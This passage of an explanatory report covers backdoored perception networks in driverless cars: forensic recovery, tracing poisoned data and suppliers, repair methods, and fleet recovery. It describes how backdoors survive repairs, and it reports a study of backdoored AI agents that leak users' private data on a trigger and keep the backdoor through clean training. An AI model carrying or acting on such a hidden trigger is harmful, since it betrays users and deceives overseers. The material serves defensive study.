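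The tool also worked on two networks that were still training. The researchers copied the memory every five minutes and poisoned the training data partway through. The trigger almost never worked in networks recovered from copies made before the poisoning, but it worked at least 97% of the time in those recovered from later copies, even after ten minutes of further training on clean data. An investigator who arrives a few minutes late might still find the backdoor, although the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive weeks of clean training.

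A crashed car would be much harder to examine than the researchers' PC. Main memory and GPU memory lose their contents when the power goes off, so a collision that cuts the power, or a tow-truck driver who disconnects the battery, could destroy the evidence. The researchers copied the GPU's memory using a debugging feature that someone normally has to enable before the program starts. The tool is also built for ordinary, undisguised versions of TensorFlow or PyTorch running in Python, whereas a car often runs a compiled program. Oygenblik and colleagues argue that investigators could extend the tool to other frameworks, but didn't test it on a compiled network.

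Protecting a model from theft can also make an attack harder to trace. The tool needs a complete copy of memory, but some computers keep models in a secure enclave, a part of memory that other programs can't read. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scrambling the layout of GPU memory so that thieves can't reconstruct a model from it. This might also hinder investigators who don't have the developer's help.

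### Showing that it was a backdoor

Oygenblik and colleagues simulated an investigation of a car that had passed its backdoor tests before sale, kept learning on the road, and then misread a traffic sign and crashed. They trained two types of sign classifier on clean images, then on batches in which 6%, 10% or 16% of the images contained a trigger, and then on clean images again. They used four kinds of trigger, all meant to produce the label "speed limit". One simulated investigator tested the model from outside with AEVA, a black-box method. The other recovered the model's weights and ran Neural Cleanse, the white-box search for small changes that make the model assign every image to one class.

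Neural Cleanse took about 1.4 hours per network and flagged the speed-limit class in every poisoned one. AEVA took about 42 to 58 hours and missed the backdoor every time. Its highest score for the speed-limit class was 2.6, well below its alarm threshold of 4.0. Recovering the weights would add at most 2.7 hours for these networks, so the white-box investigator would still finish much sooner.

The paper's text reports 32 correct detections, but eight of the 32 networks in its table were clean, so the correct number is 24. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged a second class in four of the poisoned networks. The researchers point out that an investigator could dismiss these false alarms because the speed-limit class needed a much smaller change. The table shows no alarms for the clean networks, but it also lists no test times for them.

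A positive test doesn't prove that the backdoor caused the crash. The table below shows how often each trigger worked in the poisoned networks.

| Trigger | Success in ResNet-152 (%) | Success in MobileNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98–99 | 99–100 |
| Watermark | 79–88 | 90–91 |
| Pixel | 34–70 | 1–10 |
| Pattern | 6–13 | 4–10 |

In nine of the 24 networks, the trigger worked less than 13% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged these networks too, but an investigator could hardly argue that such a weak trigger had probably caused a particular crash.

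The researchers suggest that an investigator could testify that the car would misbehave 98.1% of the time when the trigger was on a sign. In their results, however, 98.1% is one network's accuracy, and that network's attack success rate is 98.7%. The error makes little difference here, but one network with a pattern trigger had an accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 6%, so confusing the two measures in court could badly mislead a jury.

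An investigator could connect a backdoor to a crash by running the car's recorded images through the recovered network, then erasing the suspected sticker from the images and running them again. If the sign's label changes back to "stop", the sticker contributed to the error. The investigator could also add the sticker to pictures of other stop signs, and repeat all these tests on a network trained without the suspect data. That last comparison is needed because the sticker might be exploiting a weakness that nobody planted.

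Explaining the network's decision in other ways may not satisfy a court. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, warns that researchers haven't evaluated explanation methods as forensic tools and that their reliability is unknown. Most of these methods also need suitable input data, which investigators may not have.

If the car uses a supernet, an investigator would also need to know which subnetwork was running at the moment of the crash, because an attacker could have confined the backdoor largely to one subnetwork, as Oygenblik and colleagues did with VillainNet.

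### Searching the training data by forgetting

Once investigators have reproduced the error, they can look for the training examples that caused it. Removing examples one at a time doesn't work well, because the other poisoned examples keep the backdoor in place. Trying every possible group would take far too long. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the data into large clusters and discards the ones that the error doesn't depend on.

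They first calculate how the network's last layer would change if it had to forget each training example, where forgetting means giving every label equal probability. Poisoned examples tend to change the weights in similar ways, so a clustering program can separate them from most of the clean data. The program splits the data into two clusters, and the researchers make a copy of the network forget one of them while continuing to train it on everything else. They call the cluster innocent if

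$$\ell\big(F^-(x_a),\,y_a\big) \le \ell\big(F(x_a),\,y_a\big).$$

Here $x_a$ is the image the network got wrong, $y_a$ is the wrong label, $F$ is the original network and $F^-$ is the copy that has forgotten the cluster. The loss $\ell$ is low when the network is confident in the wrong label. If forgetting the cluster leaves the network at least as confident as before, the error didn't depend on that cluster. The program discards that cluster, splits the remaining data, and repeats until it can't discard any more.

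In a test on a BadNet, the average loss started at 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in the attacker's label. After the network unlearned an innocent cluster, the loss was 0.02, or about 98% confidence. After it unlearned the poisoned cluster, the loss was 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

Investigators need to know how many of the examples they find are really poisoned (the precision) and how many of the poisoned ones they find (the recall). The researchers averaged both over 1,000 errors for each attack:

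| Attack | Training examples | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 143 |
| Glasses as trigger, faces | 762 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope (clean-label), CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label), ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 194 |
| Backdoor in a malware detector (clean-label) | 600,000 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 58 |

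Of these triggers, the glasses are the most like a roadside object, because people wore real glasses in the photographs. Spectral signatures, the filter that searches a trained network's features for poisoned examples, had only 43% precision on this attack and 2% on the malware detector. Influence functions, which estimate each example's effect separately, had less than 69% precision and recall on a BadNet trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they hadn't finished running after 15 days.

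Even at 99.1% precision, a single flagged example is not enough to accuse someone. About 128,000 of the ImageNet images were poisoned, so at that precision the search would also have flagged about 1,150 clean ones. A supplier with three flagged images among thousands may have done nothing wrong.

The method can also help to rule out poisoning. If the network simply made a mistake, forgetting either of the first two clusters should disturb the wrong answer, so the program can't discard anything and the search stops. On each of five datasets, Shan and colleagues tested 100 ordinary mistakes and 100 errors from each of four adversarial-input attacks. The method attributed none of them to poisoning. Even with no false alarms in 500 ordinary mistakes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%, which matters if investigators examine thousands of crashes and very few involve an attack.

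Attackers who knew about the method couldn't easily hide from it. When they made poisoned images harder for the clustering program to separate from clean ones, the attack soon stopped working. In one test, they added 10,000 extra images to fill the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters. The method's precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

The search needs the complete training data and the exact input that caused the error. It also assumes that the attacker altered only the data, and no more than half of it. If someone changed the loss calculation or edited the finished weights, there are no poisoned examples to find, and investigators would have to compare the code and weights with earlier versions instead. The experiments used only classifiers. If a detector missed a van, investigators would have to measure its confidence that nothing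 was there, which none of these studies tested.

### UTrace and training between companies

Several carmakers could train a network together without showing one another their recordings, using cryptographic methods that let a group of servers compute on data none of them can read. But then nobody can open a suspicious clip, so the useful question is which company supplied the poisoned data.

Investigators can make the network unlearn each company's data in turn and check whether the error goes away. This fails if two companies supplied the same poison, because the backdoor still works after the network unlearns only one company's data, so both companies look innocent.

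Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, avoid forgetting altogether. They compare the direction in which each training example pushes the weights with the direction in which the misread image would push them if the network trained on it with the wrong label. The score for training example $z$ and misread image $\hat z$ is

$$I(z,\hat z) = \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\big).$$

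Here $\theta_t$ is the weights saved at checkpoint $t$ during training, $\eta_t$ is the training step size at that point, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, which gives the direction of each push. The cosine is 1 if both push the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Each company's score is the average score of its highest-scoring examples (32 in most of the image tests), so that thousands of clean examples don't mask a few poisoned ones.

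The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among ten data owners and poisoned the data of one to four of them. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified.

| Attack | One malicious owner: forgetting (%) | One malicious owner: UTrace (%) | Four malicious owners: forgetting (%) | Four malicious owners: UTrace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| BadNets with some random labels | 22 | 99 | 0 | 95 |
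| Mislabelling one group of similar images | 92 | 72 | 2 | 24 |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 79 | 35 | 9 | Under 1 |

UTrace wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of innocent owners in these tests, compared with up to 2.5% for forgetting in the BadNets tests. But UTrace is weak against clean-label attacks, and forgetting does better on Sleeper Agent. Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing such attacks may require several errors or some knowledge of the attack.

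Ranking data owners by their scores can still help when the scores are too low to accuse anyone. In tests on the Witches' Brew attack, the owner that UTrace ranked highest was always malicious, even when there were four malicious owners. Judging by the published rates, there were only 24 test cases for each number of malicious owners, so the ranking is a promising lead for investigators but not a reliable test.

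UTrace stores compressed gradients during training, so it can trace an attack even after the owners have left or deleted their data. Saving 1,000 four-byte numbers for each of 10 million clips at ten checkpoints would take 400 GB, which is small compared with the recordings. The cryptography is a bigger burden. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 tiny images, preparing the gradients took 374 hours in the less demanding of two security settings, although each trace then took less than a minute on a fast local network. The developer also has to choose the checkpoints before anyone knows about an attack, so they may not capture the moment when the network learned the backdoor.

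In federated learning, the investigator wants to know which car sent the poisoned update. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for identifying it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that such tracing typically assumes the developer stored gradient information during training. A system that hides individual updates to protect drivers' privacy would have to store them in a form that investigators could still use.

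Other studies suggest that gradients may be unreliable for tracing an attack. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that gradient-based methods did poorly on a backdoored language model because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), influence-based methods did poorly at finding the images behind a simple backdoor. Both papers propose alternatives that found nearly all the poisoned examples, but neither tested them on driving data.

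### From poisoned clips to a person

Suppose the search finds ten clips of vans with the same round sticker, and none of the vans has a box. If labellers miss 2% of vans at random, the chance of missing all ten is $0.02^{10}$, or about one in $10^{17}$. That rules out random mistakes but doesn't prove intent. If the sticker confused an automatic labelling tool, the tool could make the same mistake every time, so investigators would have to rerun it on the original clips.

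If they conclude that someone removed the boxes deliberately, they still have to find out who. Shan and colleagues note that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. A developer may buy a dataset that the seller assembled from three others, then merge it with its own recordings and remove duplicates. Unless each clip keeps a record of its origin, investigators cannot tell from the merged dataset who supplied it.

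Labels are even harder to trace. A tool may draw the first boxes, one firm may correct them and another may check the result. If the developer keeps only the final labels, nobody can tell which of the three removed a box. A log of every edit would help, but it identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. The LiteLLM attackers published malware through someone else's access, and a dishonest labeller could use a colleague's login. Companies also routinely delete old logs, possibly long before a trigger appears on the road.

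A backdoor can survive after the poisoned clip that caused it is removed in a data clean-up, because the developer may continue training from the old weights. A search of the current data would then find nothing. If the developer has kept its old releases, investigators can test the middle one with the trigger to learn which half contains the first release with the backdoor, then repeat the process on that half until they find it. With 64 releases, this would take about six tests, provided that the backdoor stayed in every release after it first appeared. Investigators could then search the data that was new in that first release.

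The supplier may also be in another country. A developer can stop using a foreign labelling firm, and sue it if the contract allows, but can't force it to hand over staff records. Police may need help from the authorities there, who may be slow or refuse. If a government ordered the attack, its investigators are unlikely to expose it.

Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker crafts an error that leads the tracing method to identify an innocent supplier as the source. They recommend that a person confirm the method's result before anyone acts on it, and they consider reliable provenance records essential for assigning blame.

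The trigger may be easier to trace than the poisoned data. Someone had to put the sticker on the sign, and recordings from other cars could show when it appeared. But that person may have had no part in the poisoning, or may have put up the sticker for unrelated reasons.

### Which records have to exist before the crash

Investigators can't recreate most of this evidence afterwards. To make tracing possible, a developer would need to keep the following:

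| Record | Use after a crash |
|---|---|
| Weights and compiled program of every release, and which release each car was running | Test the model that was driving and find the first release with the backdoor |
| Sensor data from before the crash, with the model's outputs | Repeat the error with and without the suspected trigger |
| Every version of the training data, including replaced labels | Find the poisoned examples and see when they changed |
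| Training code, packages, settings and checkpoints | Look for altered code and calculate scores like UTrace's |
| Signed log of who supplied, edited and approved each item | Connect the change to an account or supplier |

People whose actions are logged must not be able to edit the log, or an insider could remove their own entries. Privacy law may require the developer to delete some recordings. UTrace's stored gradients could still help identify the supplier of a deleted clip, but investigators could no longer look at the clip to check whether its label was wrong.

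The recorders that regulators require in cars store much less. An event data recorder saves readings such as speed, braking, accelerator use, seat-belt status and airbag deployment. In the US, it has traditionally covered the five seconds before a crash, and the road-safety regulator decided in 2024 to extend this to 20 seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a separate recorder for events such as the system's activation, a request for the driver to take over or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was installed at the time.

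Neither recorder has to store camera images, the network's outputs or its weights. For the car at the junction, the recorders could show that it didn't brake and which software it had, but not that it had classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign. That evidence would have to come from the manufacturer's logs, and the manufacturer may be the defendant. The manufacturer could make the logs more credible by sending their hashes to a regulator soon after the crash.

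## Can a backdoor be removed without starting again?

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without starting again, but the repairs that take less computation are unreliable. In tests on object detectors, fine-tuning on clean data and pruning usually left most of the backdoor in place or ruined the detector. A newer method designed for detectors worked much better on traffic signs. A developer who has a copy of the model saved before the attack is safer restoring it than trying to repair the backdoored one.

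| Remedy | What the developer needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | A stored release from before the attack | Faults that later releases had fixed |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Nearly all the poisoned examples, trusted code and a full training run | The backdoor, if enough poison is still in the data |
| Fine-tune on clean data | The weights and some clean examples | Often most of the backdoor |
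| Prune idle neurons | The weights and some clean examples | Any backdoor in neurons that also do ordinary work |
| Distil into a new model | The old model and clean examples | Whatever the old model passes on |
| Unlearn named examples | The weights and a list of poisoned examples | Some of the poison's effect, or a less accurate model |

### Going back or training again

An earlier release that never trained on the poisoned data has no backdoor to remove. To identify such a release, the developer has to know when the poisoned data was added, and testing old releases for the backdoor works best when someone has found the trigger. If the backdoor came with a pretrained network, every release may have it.

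Retraining from scratch works if the developer finds nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the developer finds only part of it. The researchers altered 1% of the training images in several datasets, removed some of the altered images, and retrained networks on the rest. Even when they removed 80% of the altered images, retraining didn't remove the harm. In CIFAR-10, the remaining 20% would be about 100 images out of 50,000.

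*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a way to find more of the poisoned training examples. The method trains a reference network over several rounds to learn the backdoor more strongly and forget clean examples. Poisoned examples then tend to have a low loss and clean ones a high loss. In a CIFAR-10 test, the split became stable after about ten rounds, but some clean images still had losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so the method can't guarantee a perfect separation.

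### Why fine-tuning is hit and miss

The clean examples used for fine-tuning never contain the trigger, so the loss does not directly penalise the network's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if the updates happen to change the weights it depends on.

This may be why results vary so much. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers with BadNets backdoors in two set-ups that differed in network type and poisoning rate, among other things. In one, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 networks. In the other, it did so in one of eight, and the average success rate was still 37%.

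Published accuracy figures can also mislead. Some papers report that a repair made a backdoored network more accurate on clean images. Xu and colleagues found that, for three attacks, a widely used benchmark stopped training before the scheduled drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The networks were unfinished, so any further training, including fine-tuning meant as a repair, could improve them. In tests on networks without a working backdoor, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points when the networks had been trained on the benchmark's schedule for one of these attacks. When the networks had been trained on a normal schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

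### Pruning idle neurons

Pruning tries to remove the part of the network that responds to the trigger. The usual procedure is:

1. Run clean images through the network and record how active each neuron in a late layer is.
2. Rank the neurons from least to most active.
3. Switch off the least active ones, a few at a time, and measure clean accuracy after each step.
4. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
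5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy. Pruning followed by this step is fine-pruning, which failed on the lane detectors described earlier.

This works if the neurons that detect the trigger do little else, as in the BadNets sign classifier.

A clean-label backdoor may not create such neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in short pulses, and pruned each network until it lost four points of clean accuracy. The attack success rate didn't change in three of the test settings. In the others, it fell by at most 28 points, and the largest drops varied widely between runs. The researchers explain that the network learns a clean-label trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary images, so those neurons are never idle. They didn't test the fine-tuning step, but they doubt it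 would remove a backdoor that pruning had missed.

### Repairs tried on object detectors

Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences for classifiers don't automatically work on detectors. Results from *AnywhereDoor* (2025) support this. Its backdoor can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them or report false ones. The table gives clean performance as mean average precision (mAP), a standard score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports wrong ones.

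| Measure | Before repair | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 53.1 | 53.6 | 18.3 |
| Attack success: objects disappear (%) | 97.5 | 95.5 | 61.1 |
| Attack success: objects get a wrong label (%) | 97.8 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Attack success: false objects appear (%) | 88.8 | 82.8 | 13.1 |

Fine-tuning alone had almost no effect on the detector's clean mAP or on the backdoor. Pruning greatly reduced the number of false objects, but the detector also lost two-thirds of its clean mAP, so it may have been reporting fewer objects of any kind. Fine-tuning the pruned detector raised its clean mAP only to 18.6.

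*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why ordinary fine-tuning is weak here. A detector makes many predictions for each image, mostly about the background, and the loss adds them all up, so the correction for a single object is a small part of the total.

Their method makes a substitute for the unknown trigger and concentrates the correction on one object:

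1. Choose an object in a clean image that the detector already finds correctly.
2. Calculate small changes to the pixels inside its box that make the detector either mislabel the object or miss it, whichever is easier. In a backdoored detector, these changes are likely to exploit the same weakness as the trigger.
3. Train the detector to recognise the object despite the changes.

Step 3 adds an extra penalty for each prediction about that object:

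$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}} = \log\!\big(1+e^{\,\tau - s_{\text{right}}}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{\,s_{\text{wrong}}-\tau}\big).$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the detector's score for the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest score for any other class, and $\tau$ is the score needed to report an object. The first term pushes $s_{\text{right}}$ above $\tau$, and the second pushes the scores for all other classes below it.

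The researchers tested three detector designs on traffic signs, using 100 clean images for each repair. The table gives median results.

| Repair | Attack success after repair (%) | Signs with the trigger still detected correctly (%) | Clean mAP, as % of value before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.2 | 35.9 | 105 |
| Pruning | 87.0 | 13.2 | 102 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 74.7 | 34.8 | 107 |
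| New method | 3.7 | 86.1 | 91 |

The 3.7% combines two kinds of attack. After the repair, attacks meant to produce a wrong label still succeeded 1.4% of the time, while attacks meant to make the model miss the sign succeeded 25.1% of the time. Another version of the method had lower rates, 0.9% and 11.2%, but was weaker on a dataset of everyday objects. A car that misses one in nine stop signs carrying the trigger is still dangerous, and a carmaker might not accept a 9% loss of clean performance either.

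The method needs few clean images. With about 25 instead of 100, the median attack success rate was 10.8%. Dunnett and colleagues also tested the repaired detectors on photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The attacks worked at least as well on these photographs as on the digital images, and the share of signs the detectors recovered varied more. The method doesn't address backdoors that create false objects, and the tests didn't include lidar, lane detectors or planners.

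### Distilling into a new network

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to give the same outputs as the old one (the teacher). If none of the training examples contains the trigger, the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to it and is less likely to learn the backdoor. But if the examples include a poisoned clip, the teacher will still output the attacker's answer for it, even if someone has corrected the label.

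Neural attention distillation (NAD), a version that takes less computation, repairs the existing network. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. NAD's success therefore depends on how well the fine-tuning worked. In the *TARE* set-up where fine-tuning removed the backdoor from every network, NAD reduced the attack success rate to 1.4%. The rate was still 48% after NAD where fine-tuning had left it at 37%.

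### Unlearning named examples

If investigators have found the poisoned clips, the developer can try to make the network forget them without a full retraining. One common approach works as follows:

1. Divide the data into examples to forget and examples to keep.
2. Calculate which change to the weights would make the network better at reproducing the poisoned labels, and move the weights the opposite way.
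3. At the same time, train on the examples to keep, so that the network doesn't forget how to drive.
4. Repeat until the response to the poison is gone or ordinary performance starts to suffer.

Each step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - \beta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big),$$

where the two gradients show how the loss on each group depends on the weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets how strongly to forget. With too small a $\beta$, the poison's effect remains. With too large a one, the network loses abilities it needs.

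In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison from their image and text models.

One of their attacks, meant to make an image classifier less accurate overall, reduced its accuracy to 81.7%. Continued training on the clean examples raised this to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Using the second step in the list above without the third reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But that method helped against an attack that made the classifier mislabel one chosen picture, where continued training usually failed. A developer would have to know the type of poison to choose between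 the two methods. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the results of unlearning depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

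The usual check on unlearning uses the network's loss to guess whether an example was in the training data, and it can miss influence that remains. Most of the methods seemed to have worked by that test. But the researchers had also added random noise to some training images and recorded it, and they could still detect its influence in the networks after unlearning.

Unlearning can sometimes succeed where retraining fails, because it can use a few known poisoned examples to find the responsible weights. Selective synaptic dampening estimates how important each weight is to the known poison and to the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poison. Goel and colleagues found that it removed a BadNets backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But it noticeably reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the poison swapped labels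 between two classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified the method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

### Backdoors that return or never leave

A repaired network can retain some of what it learned about the trigger even when the attack success rate is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that several leading methods had apparently repaired and trained them for five more passes through 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose to averages of about 82% and 85% for the two best methods. Networks that never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same images.

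Developers keep training a fleet's software on new recordings. If a dishonest labelling firm still supplies data, a few more poisoned clips could restore a backdoor the developer thought it had removed.

The researchers found one repair that lasted, which was to fine-tune the backdoored networks on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger. The attack success rate stayed low even after the extra training. A developer can do this only if it knows the trigger, which it might after a crash.

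The strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training comes from language models. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied supply-chain attacks on AI agents that browse websites or use software tools, but didn't test vehicles. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent sent the user's private information to the attacker.

In one experiment, the researchers acted as a developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. They trained the tool-using agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the web agents on a clean version of the poisoned data. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the tool-using agents and every time on the web agents. The agents also improved at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have thought the training was going well.

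Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing them. After three passes, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost a reward for responding to it. A driving agent that earns rewards in a simulator without the trigger could keep its backdoor for the same reason.

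In the fine-tuning experiment, 50% of the training data for the tool-using agents and 25% for the web agents was poisoned. These high rates may have made the backdoors unusually persistent. In the reinforcement-learning test, only 5% of the agent's training data was poisoned. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean fine-tuning removed most of a brand preference they had planted in a language model. A developer of driving software therefore can't be sure whether clean training will remove a backdoor.

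### How a repair can weaken rare-event performance

Pruning could remove a neuron that responds to overturned lorries along with one that responds to a trigger, because both are idle on almost all clean images. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset has a similar problem, because the dataset contains few unusual scenes. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that the network can overfit to such a dataset because it may not cover everything in the original training data.

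The amount of clean data greatly affects even average accuracy. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks without a working backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.8 points using 1% of the clean training data and by 0.3 points using all of it.

The loss on rare scenes could be much larger and still go unnoticed. Suppose 300 of a developer's million clips show overturned lorries. A random clean set of 10,000 clips would contain about three of them. If the repair reduced the network's accuracy on such scenes from 90% to 50%, its average accuracy on a representative test set would fall by only

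$$0.0003 \times 40 = 0.012 \text{ percentage points}.$$

None of the repair studies above measured performance on rare road events. To detect a drop in that performance, a developer would need a separate test set for each kind of rare scene, with enough examples in each.

### Why deleting a malicious file isn't enough

Deleting a malicious package or model file stops that copy from running again, but doesn't undo what it has already done. It may have copied passwords, changed training data or installed a second program, as the LiteLLM malware did.

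The developer should first disconnect the affected machine and save a copy of its memory and disk for investigators. The developer should then use a different machine to cancel and replace every password, key and token that the malware could have read. Cancelling only some of them leaves the attacker a way back in, as may have happened with Trivy. If the malware could have reached the key that signs updates, the developer also has to make the cars stop accepting updates signed with that key.

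Wiping the machine and reinstalling everything from trusted sources is safer than trying to find each malicious file. The developer should also rebuild any software that the machine produced, using reviewed code, packages with known hashes and a clean compiler. If the original compiler was altered, rebuilding with it could put the backdoor back.

The models are harder to deal with. Suppose the malware was on a training server from 3 to 10 March. Any network the server trained, converted or compiled during that time is suspect, and so is any data the server could have changed. If another team fine-tuned one of those networks on a clean server in April, the resulting network is suspect too, because it may have inherited a backdoor. The developer can restore data and weights from backups that the server couldn't alter, but has to retrain if there are none.

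### Recovering a fleet of 20,000 cars

Suppose a company runs 20,000 driverless taxis on release 44 of its perception network and discovers that the network doesn't detect vans with a certain round sticker. Tests of old releases show that the backdoor first appeared in release 41, after a labelling firm removed the bounding boxes from some clips.

The company first has to limit the danger. Stopping every car where it is could cause crashes, so each taxi should finish its manoeuvre, park somewhere safe and take no more passengers. In privately owned cars, the company could switch off automated driving after giving the driver time to take over. Restricting the service to certain roads might be enough if the trigger were tied to a place, but not if it could appear anywhere, like a sticker on a van.

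Next, the company can go back to release 40. Because the cars refuse older version numbers, it has to sign the old weights as a new release, number 45, and check that those weights still work with the current cameras and planner. If release 42 had fixed a problem with detecting cyclists at night, that problem would return, so the company might run the taxis only in daylight until it has a better network.

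It can then train the replacement, starting from release 40 rather than a repaired copy of release 44. Because a small amount of leftover poison can restore a backdoor, it should remove or relabel everything from the dishonest firm, not just the clips with stickers. Adding clips of stickered vans with correct boxes would teach the network the right response directly, as in the one repair that lasted in Min's experiments.

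The new network needs tests with the known trigger, searches for unknown ones, rare scenes and closed-loop driving. Passing them all wouldn't prove that the backdoor is gone. If the network detects the stickered van in all $n$ independent tests, the company can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%, but the figure applies only to the sticker and conditions tested. The attacker may have used a second trigger, or the sticker may work at an angle nobody tried. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test.

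Finally, the company should release the network in stages, perhaps to 200 taxis, then 2,000, then all 20,000. If each taxi drives 200 km a day, the first group covers 560,000 km in two weeks. Over that distance, a network that brakes needlessly once every 10,000 km would do so about 56 times, compared with 28 times for one that does so once every 20,000 km. The company could notice the difference before the other taxis received the update.

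The first stage would be much less likely to expose a remaining backdoor. If each taxi passes 500 parked vans a day and one van in a million has the sticker, the 200 taxis together would pass one with the sticker about every ten days. To test the repair on real roads, the company would have to put the sticker on vans itself.
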